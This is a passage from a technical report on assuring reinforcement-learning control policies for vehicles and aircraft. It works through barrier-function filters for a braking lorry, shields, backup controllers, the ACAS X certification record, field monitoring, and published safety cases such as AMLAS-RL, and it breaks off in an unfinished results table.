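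These proofs depend on the equations of motion. For the quadrotor in the table, the proposers trained a small neural network to approximate these equations, because the tools handle such networks more easily. A successful proof shows that the controller stabilises the approximation, and someone still has to measure how far a real quadrotor differs from it. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, and that no standard benchmarks exist for proofs covering many steps. The competition figures are therefore only a rough guide to what is feasible.

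The team also has to repeat both kinds of proof whenever it retrains the policy, and they may then fail.

### A barrier in front of the lorry

A protective layer doesn't have this problem, because the proof about it makes no assumptions about the policy. One common design uses a control barrier function, $h$, which is calculated from the state $x$ and is zero or positive when the vehicle is safe. The layer permits an action $u$ only if

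$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. $h$ may fall quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as $h$ does, so $h$ never becomes negative. A filter commonly executes the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025, *Guided by Guardrails*). Anyone copying formulas should check the signs first, because *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines the safe states as those where $h$ is zero or negative.

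For the army lorry, let $d$ be the distance to a stationary obstacle and $v$ the speed, both in metric units. Using $d$ itself as the barrier function would not work. At 30 metres per second and 10 metres from the obstacle, $d$ is still positive but the crash is unavoidable. The function has to subtract the stopping distance. With brakes that can slow the lorry by 6 metres per second squared and a margin of 2 metres,

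$$h=d-2-\frac{v^2}{2\times 6}$$

If the lorry brakes at $b$ metres per second squared, $h$ changes at the rate $-v+vb/6$. With the simple choice $\alpha(h)=h$, the condition becomes

$$b\ \ge\ 6\left(1-\frac{h}{v}\right)$$

At 30 metres per second the stopping distance is 75 metres, and the filter works as follows:

| Distance to obstacle | $h$ | Least braking permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 43 | None |
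| 107 m | 30 | None, but the filter is about to act |
| 92 m | 15 | 3 m/s² |
| 77 m | 0 | 6 m/s² (full braking) |

If the policy outputs a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared at 92 metres, the filter raises it to 3, but it would leave a rate of 4 unchanged. A steeper $\alpha$, such as $5h$, would delay the first intervention until 83 metres and make it harsher. Full braking must begin by 77 metres, whatever the $\alpha$.

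In a real lorry, the override must begin earlier. If 0.4 seconds pass between the sensor reading and the brakes taking hold, the lorry covers another 12 metres. The policy may not behave sensibly during that delay, so the team must also allow for the worst command it could give. If the lorry can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, it could be travelling at 30.8 metres per second when the brakes take hold, so the override has to come at about 93 metres.

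### A filter on a real robot

Guerrier and colleagues tested barrier filters with a policy that steers a small wheeled robot around one obstacle to a goal. They trained in simulation with ten random seeds, then ran one of the learned policies on a real four-wheeled robot. A policy trained with the filter on learned to reach the goal, but when the researchers switched the filter off, the robot drove straight through the obstacle's position, both in simulation and in the real arena. The filter had always intervened during training, so the policy had never learned to avoid the obstacle itself. When the researchers instead gradually reduced the filter's influence during training, the policy learned to avoid the obstacle unaided.

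A team therefore can't assume that the policy and the filter protect the lorry independently. If the policy relies on the filter in every encounter, the lorry crashes whenever the filter fails. With a filter that fails in one encounter in 1,000, that means one crash per 1,000 encounters. The rate would be one in a million only if the policy made dangerous mistakes equally rarely and independently of the filter's failures. The team should measure the policy's failure rate in simulation with the filter off before it claims any credit for the policy.

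The experiment did not test sensing, because the researchers assumed known obstacle positions and tracked the robot with a motion-capture system. It was also an easy case for a filter. Kushwaha and Biron identify two open problems with barrier filters that treat their limits as absolute. The first is that sometimes no action satisfies every limit. If the obstacle ahead requires braking of at least 5 metres per second squared, and the vehicle close behind allows no more than 3, the filter has no permitted action. The programmers must decide in advance which limit to relax. The second problem is deadlock, in which the filter keeps blocking the policy's route to its goal and the vehicle stands still indefinitely.

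### Shields and backup controllers

A shield computes in advance which actions leave the vehicle a way to stay safe, and blocks the rest. Classical shields do this for a model with a finite number of states. Suppose a vehicle moves along a row of cells. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one cell per step, and then it moves at the resulting speed. At a speed of 3, braking immediately takes it through $2+1=3$ more cells. Keeping its speed for one step and then braking takes $3+2+1=6$, and accelerating first takes $4+3+2+1=10$. With eight free cells ahead, the shield allows the policy to brake or keep its speed but blocks acceleration. If the vehicle starts with enough room to stop, it never runs out of room, even if the policy chooses its actions at random.

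The team can retrain the policy without repeating this proof, provided the vehicle and its operating domain stay the same. But Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete problems. A coarse model also makes a shield cautious, because the shield must allow for the worst position and speed within each cell. If the initial model is wrong, the shield has to change too. Mason (2018) developed a related method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies*. It restricts the agent to actions verified on a simplified model and includes a procedure for revising the restrictions when that model is incorrect.

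A layer can hand control to a backup controller instead of correcting single actions, an arrangement that aerospace engineers call run-time assurance. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular switching rule, in which the layer simulates the policy a short time ahead and switches if it predicts a violation. This rule can switch too late. For example, if the lorry's layer looks one second ahead at 30 metres per second, it predicts no collision until the obstacle is 30 metres away. Even with full braking from there, the lorry hits the obstacle at about 84 km/h.

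The remedy is to calculate the recoverable set, the states from which the backup is guaranteed to keep the vehicle safe, and to switch to the backup before the vehicle leaves that set. For a backup that only brakes, this means switching while $h$ is still zero or positive. Miller and colleagues show that this rule is safe but can be needlessly restrictive. For example, a layer with this backup will stop the lorry even if the policy was about to steer safely around the obstacle.

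Frequent interventions can also prevent the system from completing its mission. Kouskoulas and colleagues at Johns Hopkins built a fallback controller for collision avoidance with formally proved guarantees. They recognised that the fallback and the learned policy could interfere with each other and prevent progress towards the goal, for instance if the fallback turns the aircraft away and the policy turns it straight back, so they tried to verify the learned network directly.

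### When the backup is learned too

Engineers sometimes don't know enough about the vehicle to calculate a recoverable set. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns a statistical model of the vehicle's motion from data. Engineers must still supply the safe states, a backup policy and a set of states that the vehicle will not leave once inside. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn the backup policy as well.

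Their method trains one policy for the task and another solely to avoid violations. Before each action, the shield estimates the probability of ever violating the safety rule if the vehicle takes that action now and follows the backup policy from then on. With $p_t$ for this probability at step $t$, the shield lets the action through only if

$$p_t<\epsilon_t,\qquad\text{where}\quad \epsilon_0+\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2+\cdots\le\epsilon$$

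Otherwise the backup acts. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total probability of a violation then stays within $\epsilon$, provided that the backup is safe enough from every starting state and the shield's estimates are right. Unlike the average-cost limit of a CMDP, this limits the probability that a violation ever happens. The method also handles rules that depend on history. In a submarine game, for example, it kept track of the steps for a rule that required the player to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

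How the shield gets its estimates depends on what the team knows. If it knows the exact probabilities of moving between states, the shield can calculate the risk, and the guarantee holds from the start of training. If not, the shield either estimates those probabilities from experience or learns the risk directly. The first of these alternatives has a guarantee only after a great many visits to every combination of state and action. Suppose a task has 400 states, danger always becomes apparent within 10 steps, and the team allows a total risk of 1%, spread evenly over 100 steps. Each step's allowance is 0.0001, and the theorem calls for at least

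$$\left(\frac{10}{0.0001}\right)^2\times 400=4\times10^{12}$$

visits to each combination, before constant and logarithmic factors. Training may succeed with far fewer, but then this theorem gives no guarantee. The combinations also include the dangerous ones, so the team could only collect the data in a simulator.

All the experiments were simulations. In four small tasks with known probabilities, the measured safety met the target in three and was 95.1% against a target of 96% in the other, a shortfall within the reported error. For large problems, such as games played from images, the method uses neural networks for both policies and for the model of the environment, and the guarantee depends on that model being accurate enough. An assessor would then have to examine a learned backup and a learned model as well as the original policy. The method is promising for reducing violations, but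 it lacks the main advantage of a protective layer, which is that engineers can examine it by ordinary means.

### What the layer depends on

The proof of a protective layer holds only if the layer's model is valid. On the wet road where the lorry brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a layer that waits until the obstacle is 77 metres away to apply full braking will let the lorry hit it at 41 km/h. The team should model the weakest braking that the operating domain allows. At 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 30 metres per second is 112.5 metres, so the layer will intervene much more often. If that is unacceptable, the team can lower the speed limit in the wet.

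The layer also needs sensors that detect obstacles beyond the override distance and still work when the policy's own sensors don't. If they can overestimate the distance to an obstacle by 3 metres, the margin has to grow by 3 metres. If the radar misses the obstacle altogether, the layer calculates a large $h$, as if the road were empty, and a stronger proof won't help.

The backup has to work from every state in which it may take over, including difficult states created by the policy. Full braking may be safe on a straight road but make the lorry skid in a sharp turn. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup has to be a manoeuvre it can sustain, such as circling in clear airspace. The team should test the backup from the states where the layer hands over, and include the worst speed, steering angle and load.

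Finally, the layer needs enough time to read its sensors, do its calculation and act. The 0.4 seconds in the lorry example should be a measured worst case, not an average. A computer that usually finishes in 10 milliseconds may occasionally take 200, and at 30 metres per second a vehicle travels almost 6 metres in the extra time.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A team can add a detector for inputs unlike those in training, which none of the mechanisms above checks for. The detector scores how much each input differs from the training inputs and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest version is SCSC's check of minimum and maximum values. More elaborate detectors also flag unusual combinations of readings, which that check misses.

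A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can miss dangerous situations and flag harmless ones. The delivery drone came too close to a single tree in still air, a situation it had trained for, so such a detector would not be expected to raise an alarm. A radar that misses a stationary lorry reports an empty road, which is probably the most familiar input of all. A newly painted bridge, however, may differ from the policy's training data without affecting its driving.

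False alarms can also create a hazard if the vehicle brakes in response. At ten inputs a second, a detector that wrongly flags one input in 1,000 raises 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring five flagged inputs in a row would remove most of these false alarms if they occur independently, but it would delay a genuine alarm by almost half a second, during which the lorry travels more than 10 metres. A gentler response, such as slowing down and leaving a larger gap, makes false alarms more tolerable.

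A high detection rate on a collection of strange inputs is therefore weak evidence of safety. The team should run the same simulated encounters with and without the detector, and count the collisions it prevents and the needless stops it causes. The experiments by Guerrier and colleagues and by Goodall and Belardinelli compared filters, shields and training methods, not systems with and without such a detector, so they can't show whether one would help. Until a project has made that comparison for its own vehicle, it should treat the detector as a way to collect situations for retraining and not claim that it reduces risk.

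### Hazards that nobody listed

Every method described here protects only against the hazards its designers foresaw, because each one starts from a definition of the unsafe states. Miller and colleagues note that constructing a barrier function can be difficult when those states are not known in advance. The lorry's filter prevents collisions with obstacles ahead, but it would let the policy drive onto a flooded road or over a weak bridge, and $h$ would stay at a safe value throughout.

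The usual reply is that engineers can develop the layer by conventional methods at full rigor. The lorry's filter needs only a few lines of arithmetic, so engineers can trace each line to a requirement, test every condition with MC/DC, and prove the code correct. A team at Johns Hopkins showed with its fallback controller that formal proof is practical for such software, and has since applied the approach to a watchdog that keeps experimental aircraft inside a test range. A layer of this quality may also justify a lower software control category for the policy. The reply is weaker if the barrier function or the backup is itself a neural network, because Marzari and colleagues point out that the burden of verification then moves to the new network.

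A layer can cover unforeseen causes of a foreseen hazard, which answers the objection better than rigor does, since even a perfectly written filter won't detect a flood. The condition "stay able to stop before any solid object" applies regardless of what the object is or why the policy failed to brake. It works for a fallen wardrobe nobody imagined and for a reward-function fault nobody noticed, provided the sensors detect the object. Designers should therefore define unsafe states in broad physical terms rather than list known situations.

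For unforeseen kinds of hazard, the team still depends on its hazard analysis, limits on where the lorry may drive, and what it learns in service. The layer can help the team learn if it records every intervention. An override on a clear, dry road means that the policy, the sensors or the layer's own model was wrong, and the engineers can investigate before the same fault occurs somewhere the layer offers no protection.

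## Experience with optimised and learned policies in operation

Once a policy is in service, its operators can see how it handles situations that were not simulated. ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots how to avoid an impending collision, is probably the best-documented example of an approved optimised policy. Engineers compute its logic from a mathematical model instead of letting it learn by trial and error, so it is a precedent for approving an optimised policy but not a deep-learning one.

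### How ACAS X chooses an instruction

Most airliners carry an older system, TCAS II. When another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS II issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb". Its logic is a large collection of hand-written rules. An expert interviewed by the Flight Safety Foundation said that only a few people really understand them, so changing them safely is difficult. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X in 2009.

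Holland (2013) describes the new logic as a lookup table computed by solving a Markov decision process. The designers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, and assign costs to near collisions and to alerts. A procedure called dynamic programming then works backwards from the end of an encounter. If $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of advisory $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, the lowest expected cost from $s$ onwards is

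$$V(s)=\min_a\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a near collision and 1 to an alert (invented figures). If waiting leaves a 0.5% chance of a near collision and climbing now leaves 0.1%, the average penalty is 5 for waiting and 2 for climbing, so the system issues an alert to climb. If the chances are 0.05% and 0.01%, the average penalty is 0.5 for waiting and 1.1 for climbing, so it issues no alert.

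As with a learned policy, the engineers chose the costs but did not write the individual decisions. Kochenderfer (2010), in a report for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, called the certifiability of such logic a particular concern. He expected little effect on certification if engineers used the optimiser only to help write rules, but more difficulty if they used its output directly. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) also called the new approach a significant challenge for verification and certification.

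### How the FAA graded it

The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, took effect in February 2020. According to *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), the FAA classifies a missing or incorrect ACAS Xa advisory as Hazardous, the class below Catastrophic, and a false advisory as Major. If a software failure could cause a missing or incorrect advisory without warning the crew, the manufacturer must develop that software to Level B, the second-strictest of the five levels in the aviation software standard DO-178C.

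Pilots also look out for other aircraft and controllers keep aircraft apart, so the FAA tolerates a higher probability of TCAS II failure than it normally would at Level B. It does not, however, let applicants reduce the severity to "minor". This is a good rule for a learned policy too, because an independent safeguard makes an accident less likely but no less severe. Maggard reports that some applicants have wrongly rated an unannounced loss of TCAS II as minor, or as having no safety effect.

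### Thirty billion simulated hours

Before European regulators allowed ACAS Xa, the air-traffic organisation EUROCONTROL compared it with TCAS II in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes how staff built a statistical model of encounters from over 12 million flight hours of radar data. Where the data showed that a pilot had received an advisory, they removed its effect on the flight path. Otherwise the new system would have been tested on encounters that the old one had already made safer. A team that reuses driving records from an earlier policy has the same problem.

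When pilots followed their advisories, ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS II. When one pilot did not, it was about 47% safer. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories. But some results were worse:

| Situation | ACAS Xa | TCAS II |
|---|---|---|
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory | 85% | 97% |
| Encounters with an unequipped aircraft in which no traffic alert came at least 5 seconds before the advisory | 104 | 71 |
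| Both aircraft equipped, between 5,000 and 13,500 feet | Very effective | More effective |

EUROCONTROL found that the very close encounters without advisories involved aircraft converging very slowly, and that the lack of advisories did no harm in its safety simulations. It judged the loss between 5,000 and 13,500 feet to be ten times smaller than the overall gain. Both judgements seem reasonable, but an optimiser minimises a total, so it can make results worse in one kind of encounter while improving them in others. A team should report its policy's results for each kind of encounter so that reviewers can see who bears the extra risk.

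The report also distinguishes unresolved risk from induced risk. Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in a near collision without the system. If 30 of them still do (unresolved) and the advisories cause 10 new ones (induced), the risk ratio is $(30+10)/1000$, or 4%. An assessment of the army lorry's braking filter needs the same two counts, since needless braking can also cause crashes.

Thirty billion simulated hours are weaker evidence than 30 billion real hours, because the model can miss rare events. By the rule of three, a type of event that happens once in 4 million hours has about a 5% chance of being absent from the 12 million hours of radar data. The model may then never generate it, although it would happen about 7,500 times in 30 billion real hours. EUROCONTROL therefore recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in operation to catch risks missing from the simulated encounters.

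### Permission without a service record

EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) proposed allowing ACAS Xa but not requiring it, because the agency did not think its improvement over TCAS II was proven well enough to justify a mandate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) then let operators of large turbine-powered aeroplanes choose between the two systems. The permission does not cover ACAS Xo, a variant for special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches, because EASA had not assessed it.

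These rules permit a type of equipment, but a manufacturer still needs approval for its product. In September 2023, more than three years after the FAA's standard took effect, Maggard reported that nobody had applied for an ACAS Xa certification. In an April 2025 guide, EUROCONTROL still described the ACAS X systems as not approved for operations in European airspace, although the Commission had adopted its regulation two months earlier. Katz (2025) lists ACAS X among the solutions that regulators have validated and accepted, which is true of the design but gives little information about its record in service.

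A commentary from the International Federation of Airworthiness claims that ACAS X units carry a version of the logic compressed with deep neural networks. But Holland describes the logic as a table, and Maggard refers only to "optimized resolution logic". Researchers have built such networks for the unmanned version, but a team should not cite ACAS Xa as an approved neural network unless the equipment's certification documents confirm it.

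### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft and in cooling plants

Learned agents have flown the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 operated by the US Air Force Test Pilot School, as an experiment. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the project made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the agents flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. The Air Force authorised supervised test flights, which is a much weaker approval than clearing the agents for routine service.

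Even if all 21 flights had tested one unchanged policy and none had failed, the failure rate could be as high as 13% per flight. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights, so the evidence for any single version is weaker. The project is more useful as a precedent for its process, in which engineers changed the software often and a person could always take over.

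Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind have used learned controllers to cool data centres and commercial buildings. In the data-centre system, announced in 2018, the local control system checked each command against the operators' limits, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. In 2022 DeepMind researchers reported live trials of a reinforcement-learning policy in two commercial buildings, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. Those savings are not evidence of safety. A building warms up over minutes or hours, so a fallback has far more time to act than it would in a lorry. The plant's owner, rather than a safety regulator, normally gives permission to use such a controller.

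In none of these cases has a regulator certified a deep reinforcement-learning policy to carry responsibility for safety. A team seeking such certification can borrow methods from these cases, but it can't cite them as a precedent for it.

### What field records can and cannot show

Operational experience can reveal mistakes, including human ones, that designers left out of their models. When EASA proposed to require version 7.1 of TCAS II, Boeing asked for the change to be optional. EASA refused, citing incorrect responses by pilots in European airspace to the advisory to adjust their vertical speed. A simulation that assumes every pilot responds correctly would not have exposed this problem.

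Records can also show how often a protective layer overrides the policy, but a lower rate does not necessarily mean that the policy has improved. If the lorries' filter intervened twice per 1,000 hours last year and once this year, the lorries may have moved to emptier roads, or a dirty radar may have missed obstacles. The team should compare rates on similar roads and check that the layer was working. In a 2006 collision over Brazil, neither aircraft received an advisory because one aircraft's transponder and TCAS were off without its crew realising.

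After an override, engineers also can't observe what would have happened without it. They can replay the situation in a simulator with the filter off, if the simulator can reproduce how the other drivers would have reacted.

Service experience accumulates too slowly to establish the rates of rare harms. Katz plots the rate of mid-air collisions on a scale that ends at 0.1 per million flight hours, or one in 10 million hours. Operators would need 30 million hours without a collision to show with 95% confidence, from service alone, that a new system does no worse than that. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to accumulate those hours, and engineers would want to change the software before then.

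### What to record and when to investigate

The lorry should save a sequence of data around each event, perhaps from 30 seconds before it to 10 seconds after, because a log of crashes alone would leave engineers guessing at the cause. Each sequence should contain the sensor readings, the policy's command, the command that the filter let through, and what the lorry then did. If the policy has a memory, engineers need its contents at the start of the sequence to reproduce the decisions. They also need the versions of the weights, filter and sensor software.

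Some events deserve an investigation every time they happen, including collisions, stops closer than two metres to an obstacle, overrides on a clear, dry road, and measurements that contradict the safety case. For example, if the filter assumes braking of at least 5 metres per second squared and a lorry achieves only 4.5, the team should restrict that lorry's speed before looking for the cause.

For frequent, less serious events, the team can set a trigger on the rate. Suppose the tests predicted two overrides per 1,000 hours. If overrides occur independently at that rate, the number $K$ in 1,000 hours follows a Poisson distribution, and

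$$P(K\ge 6)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{5}\frac{e^{-2}\,2^k}{k!}\approx 1.7\%$$

With a threshold of six overrides, chance alone would therefore trigger an investigation in fewer than one in fifty such periods. A fleet with many groups of vehicles will get more false alarms and may need a higher threshold.

Every trigger that relies on the vehicle's own sensors will miss what those sensors miss. The team should therefore save a random sample of uneventful sequences and have people review them, preferably using footage from a separate camera. The team can also use these sequences to test any detector for unfamiliar inputs after deployment. The National Academies point out that estimates of such a detector's accuracy assume that the unfamiliar inputs used in testing represent future ones, and that nobody can check that assumption before deployment.

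The same random sample shows whether the mix of situations is changing. A learned component often performs worse in rare situations, because training favours the common ones. If roadworks double the number of lorries stopped just past a bend, the crash rate can rise even though neither the component's weights nor the vehicle has changed.

### What to renew when the weights change

ACAS X shows that a careful change can take years to approve, even though the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) expected the new method to allow faster development cycles. RTCA (2020), the American standards organisation, records that FAA offices brought a change proposal to its committee in December 2019. If the committee accepted it, the change would go into both the FAA's equipment standard and any future change to the technical standard. EUROCONTROL validated the logic with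 Change Proposal 1 in June 2022. A year later, EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023) merged Change 1 into the European edition of the standard, together with proposals from the first implementations and from work on other variants.

A new use needs its own evidence even if the method stays the same. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, US accident investigators simulated the helicopter with a developmental version of ACAS Xr, the variant for rotorcraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reports that ACAS Xr cut the risk of a near collision by more than half in simulation. The NTSB recommended that RTCA finish the standard, and that the FAA require the equipment on helicopters in the busiest airspace only after the standard is published.

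Suppose the team retrains the lorry's policy but keeps the vehicle, sensors, filter and operating domain. The following division does not come from a standard, so the team should agree it with its assessor before the first retraining.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazards and integrity levels | Keep, after checking field records for new hazards |
| Proof of the braking filter | Keep, if the proof allows for any command the policy can give |
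| Tests of the code that runs the network | Keep if the code and network size are unchanged |
| Track measurements of the lorry's motion | Keep |
| Paired simulated and real runs of the policy | Repeat |
| Proofs about the network's outputs | Repeat |
| Failure counts from simulation | Start again from zero |
| Detector for unfamiliar inputs | Recalibrate, because the training inputs have changed |
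| Service record | Keep for road and weather statistics that the policy can't influence; start a new count of failures and overrides |

The team has to test much more than the situation that prompted the retraining. Kouskoulas and colleagues list catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, among the problems of systems that learn continually. It can also happen when engineers retrain a frozen policy. To check for this, the team can run both versions through the same encounters and count the ones that the old version passes and the new one fails.

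Before release, the new policy can run in the lorry without controlling it, while engineers compare its commands with those of the old one. This exposes large differences without risk. But, as with replayed recordings, it does not test how the new policy handles situations that its own actions would create. The next step is to decide which events will end a trial, then release the policy on a few lorries with the old weights ready to restore.

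## Published safety cases for reinforcement-learning components

A safety case records which claim each piece of evidence supports. A team needs to know this to decide which evidence to renew after retraining a policy. Published safety cases for reinforcement-learning components are rare and cover research systems, such as a scale-model car and a simulated delivery vehicle. Companies tend to keep theirs private because a safety case can reveal how a product works.

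Safety cases often present their argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, parallelograms show how smaller claims support a larger one, and circles contain evidence. A diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

### An argument for a policy that keeps learning

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, drew an early argument of this kind. Their top claim is that the reinforcement-learning system is acceptably safe, and four claims support it:

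- The system is in a safe configuration.
- It can reconfigure itself safely, meaning that what it learns introduces no new hazardous behaviour.
- If it can't do that, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
- It remains safe in the fail-safe state.

The paper provides no evidence for any of the four claims. It lists seven unsolved problems, including how to choose the reward and how the system would detect that it is drifting towards danger.

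The claim about safe reconfiguration is the hardest to support. If the lorry's policy is frozen between releases, each release counts as a reconfiguration, and the team can support the claim by testing the new version. If the policy updates itself every night without being tested, the team has to rely on a protective layer to support the claim.

### A safety case for a finished model car

In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) wrote a safety case for the QCar, a model car made by Quanser. (The thesis is from York University in Toronto, not the University of York in England, where researchers developed AMLAS.) Another group had already trained a policy to drive the car indoors across a four-way junction with no traffic lights and up to three other cars.

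Sivakumar began the thesis with a hazard analysis based on ISO 26262, which produced two safety goals: preventing collisions with other vehicles and preventing unintended acceleration. Sivakumar then applied three of the six AMLAS stages (scoping, safety requirements and deployment) and produced ten documents and three arguments in GSN. The thesis omits data management, learning and verification because the policy was already trained, tested and running.

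The omitted stages normally produce most of the evidence that a policy works. One requirement in the case is that the car avoid collisions at least 96% of the time, which would permit one crash in every 25 crossings. The evidence comes from the developers' own paper, which describes four scenarios in which every car crossed safely. If each scenario ran once, four successes are compatible with a crash rate as high as 53%. Supporting the 96% figure with 95% confidence would take 74 crossings without a crash.

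The goal about unintended acceleration is also lost when the goals are turned into requirements. Sivakumar reasons that both goals are about avoiding collisions, and the requirements specify when the car must slow down or wait, but none of them limits acceleration. An assessor who traced each goal to its evidence would find none specific to this goal.

A team that inherits a finished policy may be unable to reconstruct how it was trained, but the team can still verify it, because verification needs only the policy and somewhere to test it. The end of development is therefore not a good reason to omit verification.

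### Questions in place of claims

Critics often say that people writing a safety case set out to support a claim and so tend to notice the evidence in its favour. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a framework intended to counter this tendency and demonstrated mainly on small drones. SAFE-RL adapts GSN by replacing the lowest claims with 17 questions, such as whether the system can detect when the agent meets conditions outside its training. The person answering must support each answer with evidence.

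Three reinforcement-learning practitioners, two of them co-authors, tried the framework on their own projects. One admitted having no complete answer to the question about unfamiliar conditions, but wrote that the drone could at least detect problematic situations, assuming it already had some anomaly detection on board. The published table marks this answer with a tick. Questions may prompt more doubt than claims do, but an independent reviewer who can reject an answer is still needed.

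The US Army has funded a broader scheme for armaments, the Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process. Senczyszyn and colleagues list its seven steps: AI requirements; the algorithm and simulator; reward and cost functions, together with safety requirements; training; evaluation; comparison and qualification of the trained agents; and integration and use. The hazard analysis uses RL-STPA. The safety requirements come after the simulator, which seems the wrong order. If the lorry has to stop safely on wet roads, the engineers need to know that before they decide how carefully to model tyres.

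### How AMLAS-RL changes AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process for building the safety case alongside the component. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the project's own details. The top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in its defined environment. The pattern includes an explicit assumption that those requirements are correct, and the system's own safety case has to justify them.

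The AMLAS guidance concentrates on supervised learning but suggests that reinforcement learning may also benefit, particularly from the advice on safety requirements and data management. The peer-reviewed version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), keeps the same focus and uses a road-sign detector as its example. Some people had nevertheless applied AMLAS to reinforcement learning. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page about the method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, lists Festor and colleagues' study of the AI Clinician's sepsis policy as an example of its use.

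Imrie and colleagues published AMLAS-RL in July 2025. Data management needed the largest change, although the 2021 guidance had identified it as one of two parts useful for reinforcement learning.

| Stage | What it produces | Change for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements allocated to the component | None |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements that engineers can train and test against | They describe behaviour over many steps, so they overlap with the system's requirements |
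| 3. Data management | Data requirements and three plans | Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets |
| 4. Learning | The policy, a development log and internal test results | The log includes the reward function and any cost function |
| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team | The team follows its own plan and uses measures other than the reward |
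| 6. Deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | The log records sequences of states |

Stage 3 of AMLAS covers four properties of a data set: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. AMLAS-RL applies the same properties to the source of the agent's experience, usually a simulator. For the army lorry, relevance would mean that the simulated radar has the same range and blind spots as the real one, and accuracy would mean that the simulated brakes slow the lorry as the real ones do. Balance would mean that training revisits rare, dangerous states often enough, and completeness would mean that it includes every kind of road and weather in the operating domain. A team that replaces the data-set work in ISO/PAS 8800 with work on its simulator can cite AMLAS-RL as a published precedent.

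The developers follow the training plan and use the internal test plan to choose the best policy. A separate team writes the verification plan and doesn't show it to the developers.

Stages 3 and 4 overlap more than the table suggests. The team designs the reward function in Stage 4, but the reward influences which states the agent explores, and so affects the balance of experience that the team was supposed to settle in Stage 3. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap for future work. In the meantime, a team should recheck its training plan whenever it changes the reward.

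### The delivery vehicle, stage by stage

AMLAS-RL uses a simulated delivery vehicle with 48 range readings as its running example. The vehicle starts each mission with 250 units of energy and loses one per time step. The simulator places the vehicle, its destination, eight unsafe zones and one obstacle at random.

In Stage 1, the team used HAZOP, a structured search for hazards, and found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could put the cargo at substantial risk. A collision would end the mission and endanger the people sent to retrieve the damaged vehicle. The team wrote three safety requirements:

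- **SR1:** The vehicle reaches its destination before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- **SR2:** The vehicle spends no longer than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone.
- **SR3:** The probability of hitting the obstacle on a mission is at most 0.1. (The printed wording is unclear, but the later model check uses this limit.)

The policy has complete control of the vehicle, so the requirements did not change in Stage 2. The team marked SR2 and SR3 as conflicting with the aim of reaching the destination, to warn the developers that the reward would involve a trade-off.

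The Stage 3 training plan called for an initial 500 episodes. Each would end when the vehicle arrived, crashed or reached 500 steps. The 500-step limit was twice as long as the energy would last, to give the agent more time to explore.

In Stage 4, the developers used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which trains two networks together. The critic learns to estimate how much reward will follow from an action, and the actor learns to choose wheel speeds for which that estimate is high. The paper's reward formula has a sign error. It sets the collision term to $-10$ and then subtracts it, so a crash would add 10 to the reward. The low collision rate suggests that the code is correct, but a reviewer should check the code rather than rely on the formula.

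The table gives the developers' results and the three sets of results from the verification team in Stage 5.

| | Internal tests | General verification | Starts near the obstacle | Model check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | Model built from 5,000 |
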